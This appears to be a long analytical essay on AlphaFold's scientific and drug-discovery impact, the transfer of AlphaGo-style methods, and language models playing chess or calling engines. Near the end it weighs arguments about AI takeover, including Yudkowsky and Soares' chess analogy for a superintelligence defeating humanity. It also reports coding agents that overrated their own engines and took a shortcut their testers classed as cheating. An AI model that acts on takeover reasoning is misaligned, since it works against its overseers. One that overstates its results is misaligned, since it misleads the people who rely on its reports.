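Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, found that AlphaFold's predictions for 102 proteins matched X-ray data less closely, on average, than the published structures did. Some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published structures it was scored against, because those contain mistakes too. The team compared each prediction and each published structure with a map of the protein's electrons, which they had computed from the X-ray data without using the published structure. On a scale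 where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56 and the published structures 0.86.

A prediction could differ from a crystal structure simply because proteins flex. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of structures solved from differently packed crystals of the same protein. The table gives the distance between matching carbon atoms in the main chain.

| What Terwilliger and colleagues compared | Median difference | Share of atoms more than 2 ångströms apart |
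|---|---|---|
| Predictions with confidence above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
| Predictions with confidence of 80–90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| Predictions with confidence of 70–80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Predictions with confidence below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |
| Two different crystals of the same protein | 0.3 ångströms | 5% |

Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differed from the experimental structure about twice as much as a second experiment would have. Most atoms were nearly right, but a few were badly wrong.

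Drug designers care most about the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the main chain, because drugs often bind to them. Among reasonably confident predictions, 7% of side chains clearly conflicted with the experimental data, compared with 2% for the pairs of crystals. The rate was also 7% for the amino acids that biologists had singled out in their papers.

If a drug touches 15 side chains and each has a 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.93^15, or about 66%. At the 2% rate, it is 26%. Errors probably cluster, which would make both figures somewhat too high. But the gap between them explains why Terwilliger told Berkeley Lab that the badly wrong parts are unusable for detailed work such as drug discovery. His colleague Paul Adams added that the same models are very useful for comparing proteins' overall shapes to study their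 evolution.

The test proteins were also easy for AlphaFold. Its confidence score was above 90 for 86% of their amino acids, compared with only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape, so an experiment wouldn't reveal one either.

### Later rounds of CASP and AlphaFold 3

After 2020, there was little measurable progress left to make on single proteins, so attention at CASP moved to complexes, in which several proteins fit together. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round, but the leading groups built on its published code. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022) reports that a version of AlphaFold for complexes could accurately predict about half of those with up to six chains. In the 2024 round, predicting how antibodies attach to their targets remained difficult. CASP normally presents its results at the end of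 the year, so the 2026 results are not out yet.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including many drugs. AlphaFold 2 did not account for these other molecules, one of the main limits that Terwilliger and colleagues described. A prediction of a drug in its binding site is still a hypothesis, though, and the protein may change shape in ways the program fails to predict.

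A shortage of experimental data may hold back further gains. The blogger couteiral doubts this in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, and also doubts that computing power is the problem, since training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices. But AlphaFold also depended on the 130,000 structures in the public archive, which would cost about $13 billion to produce at Hill and Stein's price of $100,000 each.

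### The step that became easier

Nearly three-quarters of the structures that Hill and Stein studied came from X-ray crystallography. Researchers make the protein, purify it, grow it into a crystal and fire X-rays through it. To compute the structure, they need both the brightness of each spot in the resulting pattern and the phases of the waves, meaning how their peaks line up, but the detector records only the brightness.

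Most crystallographers get the missing phases by molecular replacement, which takes approximate values from a similar protein whose structure is already known. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence. Researchers studying a protein with no such relative had to find the phases by slower methods.

Crystallographers can now use a predicted structure as the starting model for molecular replacement when a protein has no close solved relative. Before AlphaFold's release, they used the method about 40 percentage points less often for such proteins than for those with a close solved relative. Hill and Stein found that this gap had shrunk to less than 10 points by early 2024. Among users who lacked a relative and reported their starting model, more than half had used an AlphaFold prediction. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which a prediction worked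 after every starting model from the experimental archive had failed.

Software now combines predictions with experimental data. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a program that alternates between predicting a structure and rebuilding it to fit the X-ray data. Biologists also fit predictions into blurred images from cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen proteins. Predictions helped them model the nuclear pore, the large gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus.

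AlphaFold does much less for the earlier steps. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites an American programme that tried to solve protein structures on an industrial scale from 2000 to 2017. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up as published structures, because work on the others failed at some stage, for instance when researchers couldn't produce or purify enough of the protein. According to a second-hand estimate on a blog by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, laboratory researchers now spend 40% of their time on structure determination, down from 47%. A modest saving like this would be expected if only the later steps became faster.

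### Experiments after the release

Hill and Stein found no decline in the number of new structures added to the public archive from 2017 to early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. If predictions could replace experiments, the number should have fallen. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data researchers had collected after AlphaFold's release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also published work on new structures about as often as before.

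Hill and Stein point out that expert scientists may prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do, even if it is no longer the best use of their time. In the editorial *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (2023), Read, Baker and colleagues argue that experiments are still necessary. As structural biologists, they have an interest in that conclusion. But Read also helped measure AlphaFold's errors, and those errors are a good reason to keep checking its predictions.

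Total output can stay level while the kind of work changes. For about 530,000 proteins, Mohnen and Gans measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with usable confidence. They compared how the rate of new structures changed after AlphaFold's release for well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. A usable prediction covering the whole protein raised the rate by 41%.

This is a relative effect, so it doesn't contradict Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat. Suppose laboratories publish 200 structures a year, half of them of well-predicted proteins. If they shift to 117 structures of well-predicted proteins and 83 of other proteins, the ratio of the first group to the second rises by 41%, but the total is still 200.

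Most of the extra work was on proteins that already had a structure, for which the rate rose by 64%. Researchers used the predicted shape as a starting point and studied what AlphaFold 2 couldn't supply, such as other shapes the same protein takes or how it binds a drug or a partner molecule. Work with cryo-electron microscopy grew, while X-ray work did not change significantly. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and completely new types of fold became rarer. Mohnen and Gans worry about this because the structures that laboratories solve today will train the next prediction programs.

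Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted a protein as novel if nobody had published the structure of a protein with a closely similar sequence. The share of laboratories' projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. They estimate that by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

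That estimate depends almost entirely on assuming that the old decline would have continued, since three and a half years at 1.2 points a year comes to 4.2 points. Sun and colleagues also found the change mainly in papers that cite AlphaFold. This suggests that AlphaFold played a part, but researchers who had already chosen an unfamiliar protein had the most reason to use a prediction. Mohnen and Gans have a better comparison group because they compare proteins within the same year, but their method can't detect any benefit shared by well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. Both papers are early versions, and it remains unclear whether AlphaFold led experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them.

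*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimated AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists, and found that the effect shrank between 2022 and 2024. The researchers attribute this to easier tools, including a website for AlphaFold 3, that let biologists manage without a specialist.

### Papers about neglected proteins

Many more scientists use protein structures than solve them, and there is stronger evidence that AlphaFold affected the work of those who use them. In a curated database of about 547,000 proteins, only about 8% had an experimental structure before the release. AlphaFold gave biologists little new information about these proteins, so Hill and Stein compared papers about them with papers about the rest, leaving out papers that reported structures.

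Research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. The comparison assumes that without AlphaFold both groups would have grown at the same rate. Suppose papers on solved proteins go from 100 to 110 a year, while papers on unsolved ones go from 10 to 13.2. The relative increase is 1.32/1.10 − 1, or 20%, but that is only about two extra papers. The percentages make the change look larger than it was in number of papers, because solved proteins had attracted at least nine times as many papers each.

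The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, which makes the assumption more credible. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, as expected if the predictions caused the shift.

Hill and Stein give an example of a prediction leading to new work. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with reproduction, and its predictions suggested that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg. Pauli's team confirmed this with experiments and published the result in 2024.

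### Publications, patents and clinical articles

Another study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, compares people who used AlphaFold with people who did not. They did the study for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation. Google DeepMind supported the work, and the Lab says it kept full control of the method and report.

They counted a scientist as an AlphaFold user from the scientist's first citation of it. They matched users with other structural biologists who had similar locations, fields, publication records and citations, then compared how each group's output changed. They also looked at scientists who had adopted other prominent new methods, AI-based or not. The table gives the estimated differences from ordinary structural biology.

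| Outcome | Papers linked to AlphaFold | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Does not apply | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations in other papers | +28.9% | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Citations in patents | +36.8% | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations in clinical articles | About double | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Researchers who used AlphaFold also submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, although the field's total hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that active laboratories adopted the program sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that matching can't rule this out and that they can't claim AlphaFold caused the differences. They also found that publication counts were already diverging before people adopted it, so the small gains in the first row are especially doubtful.

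The patent result is also weaker because researchers who took up other new protein prediction methods had a similar increase in patent citations. People who adopt new methods early may tend to do commercially useful work.

Google DeepMind (2025) highlights that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. This figure is for papers, and scientists who adopted AlphaFold showed no such gain. A citation in a clinical article also doesn't show that the research led to a treatment.

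It is unclear which scientists benefited most. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say a study by Yu found that AlphaFold narrowed the citation gap between prominent and less prominent structural biologists, but Hill and Stein say it found that the gap widened. The two accounts cite versions of the study dated 2024 and 2026, so Yu's results may have changed.

### From a structure to a drug

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it works. Hill and Stein divide drug development into four stages and illustrate them with saquinavir, an HIV drug. Biologists first showed that the virus needs a certain enzyme to reproduce, and others solved the enzyme's structure in 1989. Chemists used the structure to design molecules that would block the enzyme. The best candidates went through safety studies, mostly in animals, and then trials in people. The AIDS emergency sped up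 the review, and regulators approved saquinavir in 1995. The whole process normally takes 10–15 years.

AlphaFold can supply the structure almost at once, but this shortens the process only by the time that structure work took. For any one step,

share of total time saved = share of time the step takes × (1 − 1/speed-up of that step)

Suppose determining protein structures takes 5% of a 12-year drug programme, or about seven months. Making it ten times faster would save 4.5% of the total time, and removing it would save 5%, leaving more than 11 years. The saving is smaller if chemists can do other work while they wait for the structure. If human trials take seven years, the programme would take at least seven years even if a system did everything before the trials instantly.

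The 5% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the structure would have arrived eventually. For a protein that nobody could crystallise, a good prediction might make a drug programme possible. Better structures could also lead to better candidates. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials and better design raises that to one in eight, a company needs 20% fewer programmes for each approved drug, a much larger gain than the seven months. But drugs often fail because blocking the target doesn't help patients, and a protein's shape gives little guidance about that.

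Hill and Stein looked for an effect in the second stage by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no significant increase through 2024 in tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly supplied. They could have missed a moderate increase, because the estimate is imprecise and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished.

Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that chemists are waiting for biologists to show which proteins matter in disease. A company won't look for a molecule to block a protein until experiments on cells and animals have shown this. Papers on the role of previously unsolved proteins in disease have increased markedly since 2023, so drug research on them may follow. Another possible reason is that laboratories had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt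 this, because an American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

The later steps can be slow even with the newest programs and plenty of money, as they have been at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company DeepMind's parent set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. In January 2025 Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, said he expected drugs designed with AI to be in trials by the end of that year, but the company did not begin its first trial in 2025.

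## Whether the ability or the method carried over to other tasks

Training methods and general lessons about building these systems can carry over to new tasks more easily than trained programs can. Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, grew out of the company that built AlphaGo, but it doesn't use a Go program in that work. AlphaGo can't predict a protein's shape, nor was AlphaFold built to play Go. General language models can also use another program's ability, for example by running a chess engine without being good at chess themselves.

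### Trained programs stay at their own game

A game network has fixed inputs and outputs. AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a number for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing, while AlphaZero's chess network outputs numbers for 4,672 possible moves. The Go network can't take a chess position as input, so DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network, starting from random play, for each of its three games.

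Ability can fail to carry over even within one game. Leela Chess Zero was far stronger than any person at ordinary chess, but its developers had to train new networks before it could play well against strong players when it started without a rook or a queen.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaProof

AlphaGo's training method carried over much further. DeepMind published a paper on each step in the table, describing what the program took from earlier ones.

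| Program | What researchers kept | What they rebuilt | What supplied the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Search guided by a network, and self-play | Removed the human games and merged two networks into one | The result of each game of Go |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | The training loop and most of its settings | The coding of positions and moves for each game | The result of each game, including draws |
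| MuZero, 2019 | The loop | Replaced the rules used in search with a learned model | Game results, or points in a video game |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | AlphaZero's search and training | Recast a mathematical problem as a one-player game, with a new network | The number of multiplications used |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | AlphaZero's search and training | Added a language model and about 80 million practice problems | A program that checks proofs |

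AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the rules of the game to possible moves. MuZero instead learns to predict what it needs for planning, such as the likely result and the best next move. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. Researchers again trained it separately for each game.

AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method needs 8 multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices and 64 for two 4-by-4 ones. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7, and using it twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind's researchers turned the problem into a game in which the player must clear a grid of terms. Each move uses one multiplication to remove some of the terms and loses the player one point, so the method with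 the fewest multiplications scores best. AlphaTensor found a method for 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved one more. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while the students had nine hours in all.

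For each new task, researchers needed a way for the computer to score its own attempts exactly and with little computation. They also had to rebuild more of the system as they moved away from board games. AlphaZero needed little beyond a description of each new game, while AlphaProof needed a language model and tens of millions of formal math problems.

Other groups have reproduced the core method, so the evidence that it works doesn't come only from DeepMind. DeepMind did not publish its code, but *Learning to Play* lists versions that outsiders built from the papers, including Tencent's PhoenixGo. One began as a course project with a network of only a few layers, to suit modest computers.

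In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, which fits the published record. He also says that a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but doesn't explain which parts of AlphaGo it used. The essay is a developer's anniversary account of his own company's history, which is weaker evidence than a paper that sets out the method.

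Some of his other examples look more like analogies. He compares AlphaGo's search for moves with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better programs. AlphaEvolve scores each program automatically by running it and measuring the result, but it doesn't improve by playing itself. The company's "co-scientist" has agents debate hypotheses, and the only outside check on a hypothesis is an experiment. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had solved, so AlphaGo probably contributed confidence and experienced staff to it more than an algorithm.

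### Thinking time in poker and in language models

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, drew a more general lesson from poker about letting a program think during play. Their earlier program, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015. It acted almost instantly, using a strategy computed beforehand, while the professionals sometimes stopped to think about a hard decision. Brown and Sandholm then had Libratus work out a more detailed strategy during the hand. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that 20 seconds of thought per hand had helped as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger.

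The figure comes from a speaker's recollection in a talk, but an effect of that size is plausible. Search added 2,130 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, gaining that many points through training alone would take about 18,000 times as much computation. Searching during play can also make training cheaper. Pluribus's developers computed its basic strategy in eight days on one server, for about $150 at cloud prices.

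Poker programs could not use the search method from Go unchanged. A Go position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards, so the program has to work out a strategy for every hand it might hold. *Student of Games*, which DeepMind researchers published in 2023, combined both kinds of search in one method that played chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game with a hidden player. It beat a strong poker program but was much weaker than AlphaZero at Go.

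When Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote publicly that methods like these were specific to each game and that he wanted to find a general version. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and named Brown among its contributors. His account is not just hindsight, because he stated the aim more than a year before the model appeared.

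But o1 does not visibly use the poker algorithm. Brown has described it as a model that generates a very long chain of thought, while Libratus calculated strategies for a game with known rules. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more arithmetic problems when they write out intermediate steps, and that work was not based on poker research. Results in the games probably led people to use more computation on each answer, but OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training for outsiders to measure the games' influence.

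### How well general language models play

Language models' results in chess tests vary widely with the rules. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, held a chess exhibition for eight models. Jacobs's *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete* reports that the models could not consult engines, received no list of legal moves and could forfeit by repeatedly choosing illegal ones. OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1,686 and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, a rating of 1,395. A program needs a rating of about 3,000 to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship.

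*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure for o3, a rating of 758 on its lowest reasoning setting against a chess engine set to low strength. The study first had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Only models trained to reason before answering scored above 50%. Models without that training won 0.7% of their games on average, and lost 72% through errors such as failing to submit a valid move.

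The two ratings for o3 use different scales and reasoning settings. The test format also affected scores. In LLM CHESS, a model normally had to request the board and the legal moves before it could act. When the researchers supplied these directly, a small OpenAI model, o4-mini, raised its score against the random player from 73% to 97%, so the test partly measured how well a model handled the procedure.

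Newer models are much stronger. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated two leading models from 2026 and their own chess-playing language model, Queen. The table uses Lichess's blitz rating scale, on which Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2,730. Several of the ratings come from Novaknown's summary of the results, *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

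| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's chess network without search | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen, which contains that network | 2,697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| Queen's language model without the chess network | 514 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster. It would probably beat most casual players.

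Novaknown points out that Queen's rating is based on 32 games against eight programs, with no human opponents. By the error formula in LLM CHESS, a rating from 32 games is uncertain by at least 120 points either way. If the general models played a similar number, the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini could easily be wrong, but the gap to grandmasters is too large to be due to chance.

The estimate for Gemini may depend on the test. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post, reports that the site ChessBench rated a preview of the same model at only 1,149. This is weak evidence because a chatbot wrote the post's summary, but a gap that large would not be new, given o3's two ratings. None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

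Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the best move in each of 100 new positions, which avoids the difficulties of full games. In December 2025 every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five people each tried a sample of 20, and the best two, rated 2,400 and 2,035, both solved 75%. A player rated 2,265 solved only 50%, which shows how much luck affects a score on 20 puzzles. The people's sample was somewhat harder than the full set, so the comparison slightly understates their lead over the models.

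Results for the other games give less evidence of how models compare with people. Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, a game about detecting liars, in early 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the tables for chess and Werewolf. The poker event was a two-player no-limit tournament between language models, so it could not show how any of them would do against Libratus or a professional. A short tournament would also leave too much to luck. In Diplomacy, researchers have had general models play full games without special training, unlike Cicero, which Meta built for the game, but those models have mostly played against other models.

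### Why good mathematics does not bring good chess

By 2026 the best language models were no longer bad at chess by ordinary standards, but they were still much worse at it than at mathematics, where Gemini had reached gold-medal level a year earlier.

Ruoss and colleagues' network, which plays blitz chess at grandmaster level, is of the same general type as a language model but was trained only on chess, so the design of language models is not what keeps them from playing well. Companies train their general models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and customers value the skill. They have less reason to train them heavily on chess, whose broader significance Epoch AI itself calls low.

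Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' chess results and their scores on a programming test. Some general reasoning skill therefore seems to help with both, without replacing practice at chess.

A single mistake can also lose a chess game. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. With medium reasoning, o4-mini blundered on 4.2% of its moves. If blunders are independent, the chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.958^40, or about 18%. A chess player can't take a move back, whereas someone writing a proof or a program can correct mistakes before handing in the work.

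Text is also an awkward way to represent a board, because language models process words in fragments that don't correspond neatly to squares. Bhaskar and colleagues added a special symbol for each of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece before training Queen, partly because a general model associates "bishop" and "knight" with meanings unrelated to chess.

### Calling an engine

A general system can avoid most of this trouble by running a program that already plays well. In March 2026 Lee Sedol, who had played AlphaGo, attended an event in Seoul held by the Korean startup Enhans. The Korea Herald reports that he discussed with Enhans's chief executive how AI might help beginners learn Go. The company's AI agents then searched the web, designed an interface, wrote the code and added an existing open-source Go engine. About 20 minutes later Lee had a playable program without having written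 any of it.

After a brief game, Lee said that the program seemed stronger than the AlphaGo he faced in 2016, though it did not feel like the strongest available. This was an impression at a company's demonstration, but it is easy to believe because others had already done the difficult work of training the engine, and the agents only had to find and connect it.

Agents can also improve an engine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* describes how Nicholas Carlini had Claude, Anthropic's language model, work on programs for a 1995-era computer. Claude's changes raised the rating of Crafty, a 1996 chess engine, from about 2,400 to 3,000 at ten seconds a move. A version of Stockfish adapted to the old machine reached 3,100, well above any human player. Claude supplied skilled programming, but much of the chess strength came from decades of work by engine developers.

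Agents that write an engine from scratch do less well. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, with no chess advice. The strongest, in common languages that run fast, reached ratings of about 1,900 to 2,100. A typical engine in a mainstream language cost an estimated $2 to $30. A few of the agents called an existing chess library instead of writing the chess part themselves. The researchers classed this as cheating, though it would be the sensible choice in most practical work.

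The same approach works outside board games. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the first area of the online role-playing game on a private server in 40 minutes without dying. It navigated by writing a helper that passed the server's map files to an existing route-finding library. The account comes from the developer who ran the experiment, and the model could read quest data that an ordinary player would have to look up.

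Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by connecting Leela's network to a small language model, which reads the network's internal representation of the board as it writes. This approach is partway between learning a skill and calling a tool. In a training loop based on AlphaZero's, the model analyses the positions after its most promising moves, combines the analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learns to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish filters out bad suggestions. Over seven rounds Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, still 290 points below the chess network it contains.

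Queen's explanations are less convincing than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 2.76 out of 5 for whether the chess ideas made sense together, and gave its own answers 3.61. This is weak evidence, because the model was grading its own work against a rival's and no human players took part. But the low score fits the researchers' warning that Queen can make up a pattern that isn't on the board and then learn from it.

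### What this does to "narrow" and "general"

Morris and colleagues classify Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. A general agent that can run Stockfish is better than people at chess only if the rules allow tools. Kaggle banned engines from its contest because the results would otherwise have shown only which model could start one. A rating of a general system therefore has to specify whether it covers the model alone or also the tools it can use.

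If its tools count as part of it, a general system can gain a superhuman skill on the day someone publishes a program that has it. The model doesn't need to carry any ability over from one task to another. Hassabis expects future systems to work this way, and gives the example of a model that calls AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure. People can use the same programs, so the system has an advantage at the task itself only over people who don't.

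Relying on a tool works only where a good one exists, and the strongest so far come from tasks with a clear score or many known answers. A system that uses an engine also inherits its faults, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, and has to judge how far to trust it. The coding agents in Acher and Jézéquel's experiment judged their engines badly. They tested them without being asked, but played too few games and rated them 200 to 1,100 points too high. An engine overrated by 200 points scores about 24% against opponents who really have the rating it was given, and the agents used these ratings to decide when to stop improving their engines.

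## What sceptics and defenders may each infer

Sceptics and defenders of the idea of superintelligence both generalise from four games and one scientific problem to a much wider range of tasks. Most of their premises are true, and their errors are usually in the last step of the argument.

### No power outside the game

One sceptical argument starts from how little happened after the machines won:

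1. Programs have been far better than people at chess for about two decades and at Go for almost one.
2. They gained no power outside those games.
3. People adapted, and kept control of both the tournaments and the programs.
4. So AI systems that surpass people at other tasks won't gain power over people either.

Stafford's reassuring account of chess clubs comes close to this, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't depend on it. In their Knight Columbia essay, they expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and tight limits on what a system can access.

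The history is broadly right, except in online poker, where sites struggle to keep programs out. But AlphaZero could only choose moves. It could not send messages or spend money, and it had no aim that money would have served. It would have done nothing but play whether or not more general systems are dangerous, so the fact that it did nothing else is very weak evidence on that question.

A better test needs a program whose results are worth something outside the task. Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, pay whoever forecasts best. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer at the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on one of them, Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped. The power this gave was modest, and it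 went to the program's owner. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the developer told the blogger Scott Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his program had already taken the easy money.

Sceptics can fairly infer that a high score gives a system no power by itself. Power also takes access to money, machines or people's trust, and organisations control much of that access. The games don't show how well organisations would control a system that had both that access and its own aims. They also don't show that people would adapt as comfortably as players have where no federation can ban the machines.

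### Chess as a special case

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the nature of the tasks instead:

1. Machines far outdo people where a human limitation, above all speed, holds people back, as in chess.
2. Few real tasks reward fast sequential calculation or quick reactions.
3. At many other tasks, people already perform close to the limit set by chance.
4. So AI will far outdo people at relatively few real tasks.

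The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the ones about speed are doubtful. Networks play strong chess and Go without calculating ahead, so speed during play doesn't fully explain the machines' lead even there. Speed also helps with more tasks than the argument implies. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published by Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Much office work is reading and writing, which people do slowly.

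The premise about chance needs checking task by task. Chess and Go can't help with that, because neither involves any chance.

### Nothing special about the human level

Defenders of the idea draw a different lesson from the same games:

1. The best human level was no barrier, and programs kept improving after they passed it.
2. Once they were well ahead, human help soon added little.
3. General learning methods replaced the knowledge that people had built in by hand.
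4. So general AI systems will pass people at most other tasks too, and people working with them will add little.

The strongest point is that human ability is not a barrier for machines. A single superhuman chess engine refutes the belief that machines can't, in principle, exceed the people who build them. In Jones's experiments with Hex, strength rose smoothly with computing power until play was perfect.

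"Soon" is more doubtful. In 2005, teams of people and computers still beat engines playing alone. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor put the end of the human contribution at around 2013. If that's right, people remained useful for about 16 years after Deep Blue won, though nobody has run the controlled match that would settle the date.

The claim about general methods is true of AlphaZero, but the rules of chess gave it a perfect simulator to practise in. Narayanan and Kapoor compare its self-play with the development of self-driving cars, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data and then better cars. That process took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because developers couldn't safely expand each round of driving much beyond the last.

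Defenders therefore go wrong when they extend results from tasks with fixed rules and perfect simulations to practise in to settings that have neither. No program simulates an economy or a sick patient as exactly as AlphaZero could simulate chess. People may still be a long way from the best possible performance in those settings, but results in the games don't show how a machine would reach it or how long that would take.

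### Lessons from the history of chess

Some critics use chess history to suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will age badly. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost 4–0 to a machine in 1989. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match, but by a smaller margin. These critics say Narayanan and Kapoor are now repeating Kasparov's later argument for mixed teams of people and engines.

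This is a fair warning that a partnership with a machine may not protect people's standing at a task forever. But people on the other side also made bad predictions about chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Chess is also a convenient example because we already know the sceptics were wrong about it.

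In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use chess engines to argue that we can expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity without knowing how it would do so. Someone playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but they can confidently predict that it will win.

The chess analogy is a good reply to people who feel safe because nobody can describe, step by step, how an AI would win. Failing to think of a winning method is no evidence that there isn't one. But our confidence in Stockfish comes from a huge record of games under the same rules, against opponents much like the person at the board. The forecast changes with the conditions. Stockfish without its queen usually loses to an amateur, and KataGo lost to players who knew one trick. No comparable record exists for conflicts between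 people and AI systems. The analogy shows what to expect if a system is as far ahead of people in general ability as Stockfish is at chess, but not whether any system will be.

### How the choice of tasks weakens the evidence

Researchers worked on chess, Go and poker partly because a computer can score them exactly and play them millions of times. Protein structure prediction also had a score and many known answers. Anyone generalising from these successes has to allow for how people picked the tasks.

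Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Take two views about how common headroom is. On the "many" view, half of all important real tasks have a lot of headroom. On the "few" view, only one in twenty does. Suppose also that AI eventually gets far ahead wherever there is headroom. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence on "many" ÷ chance of the evidence on "few")

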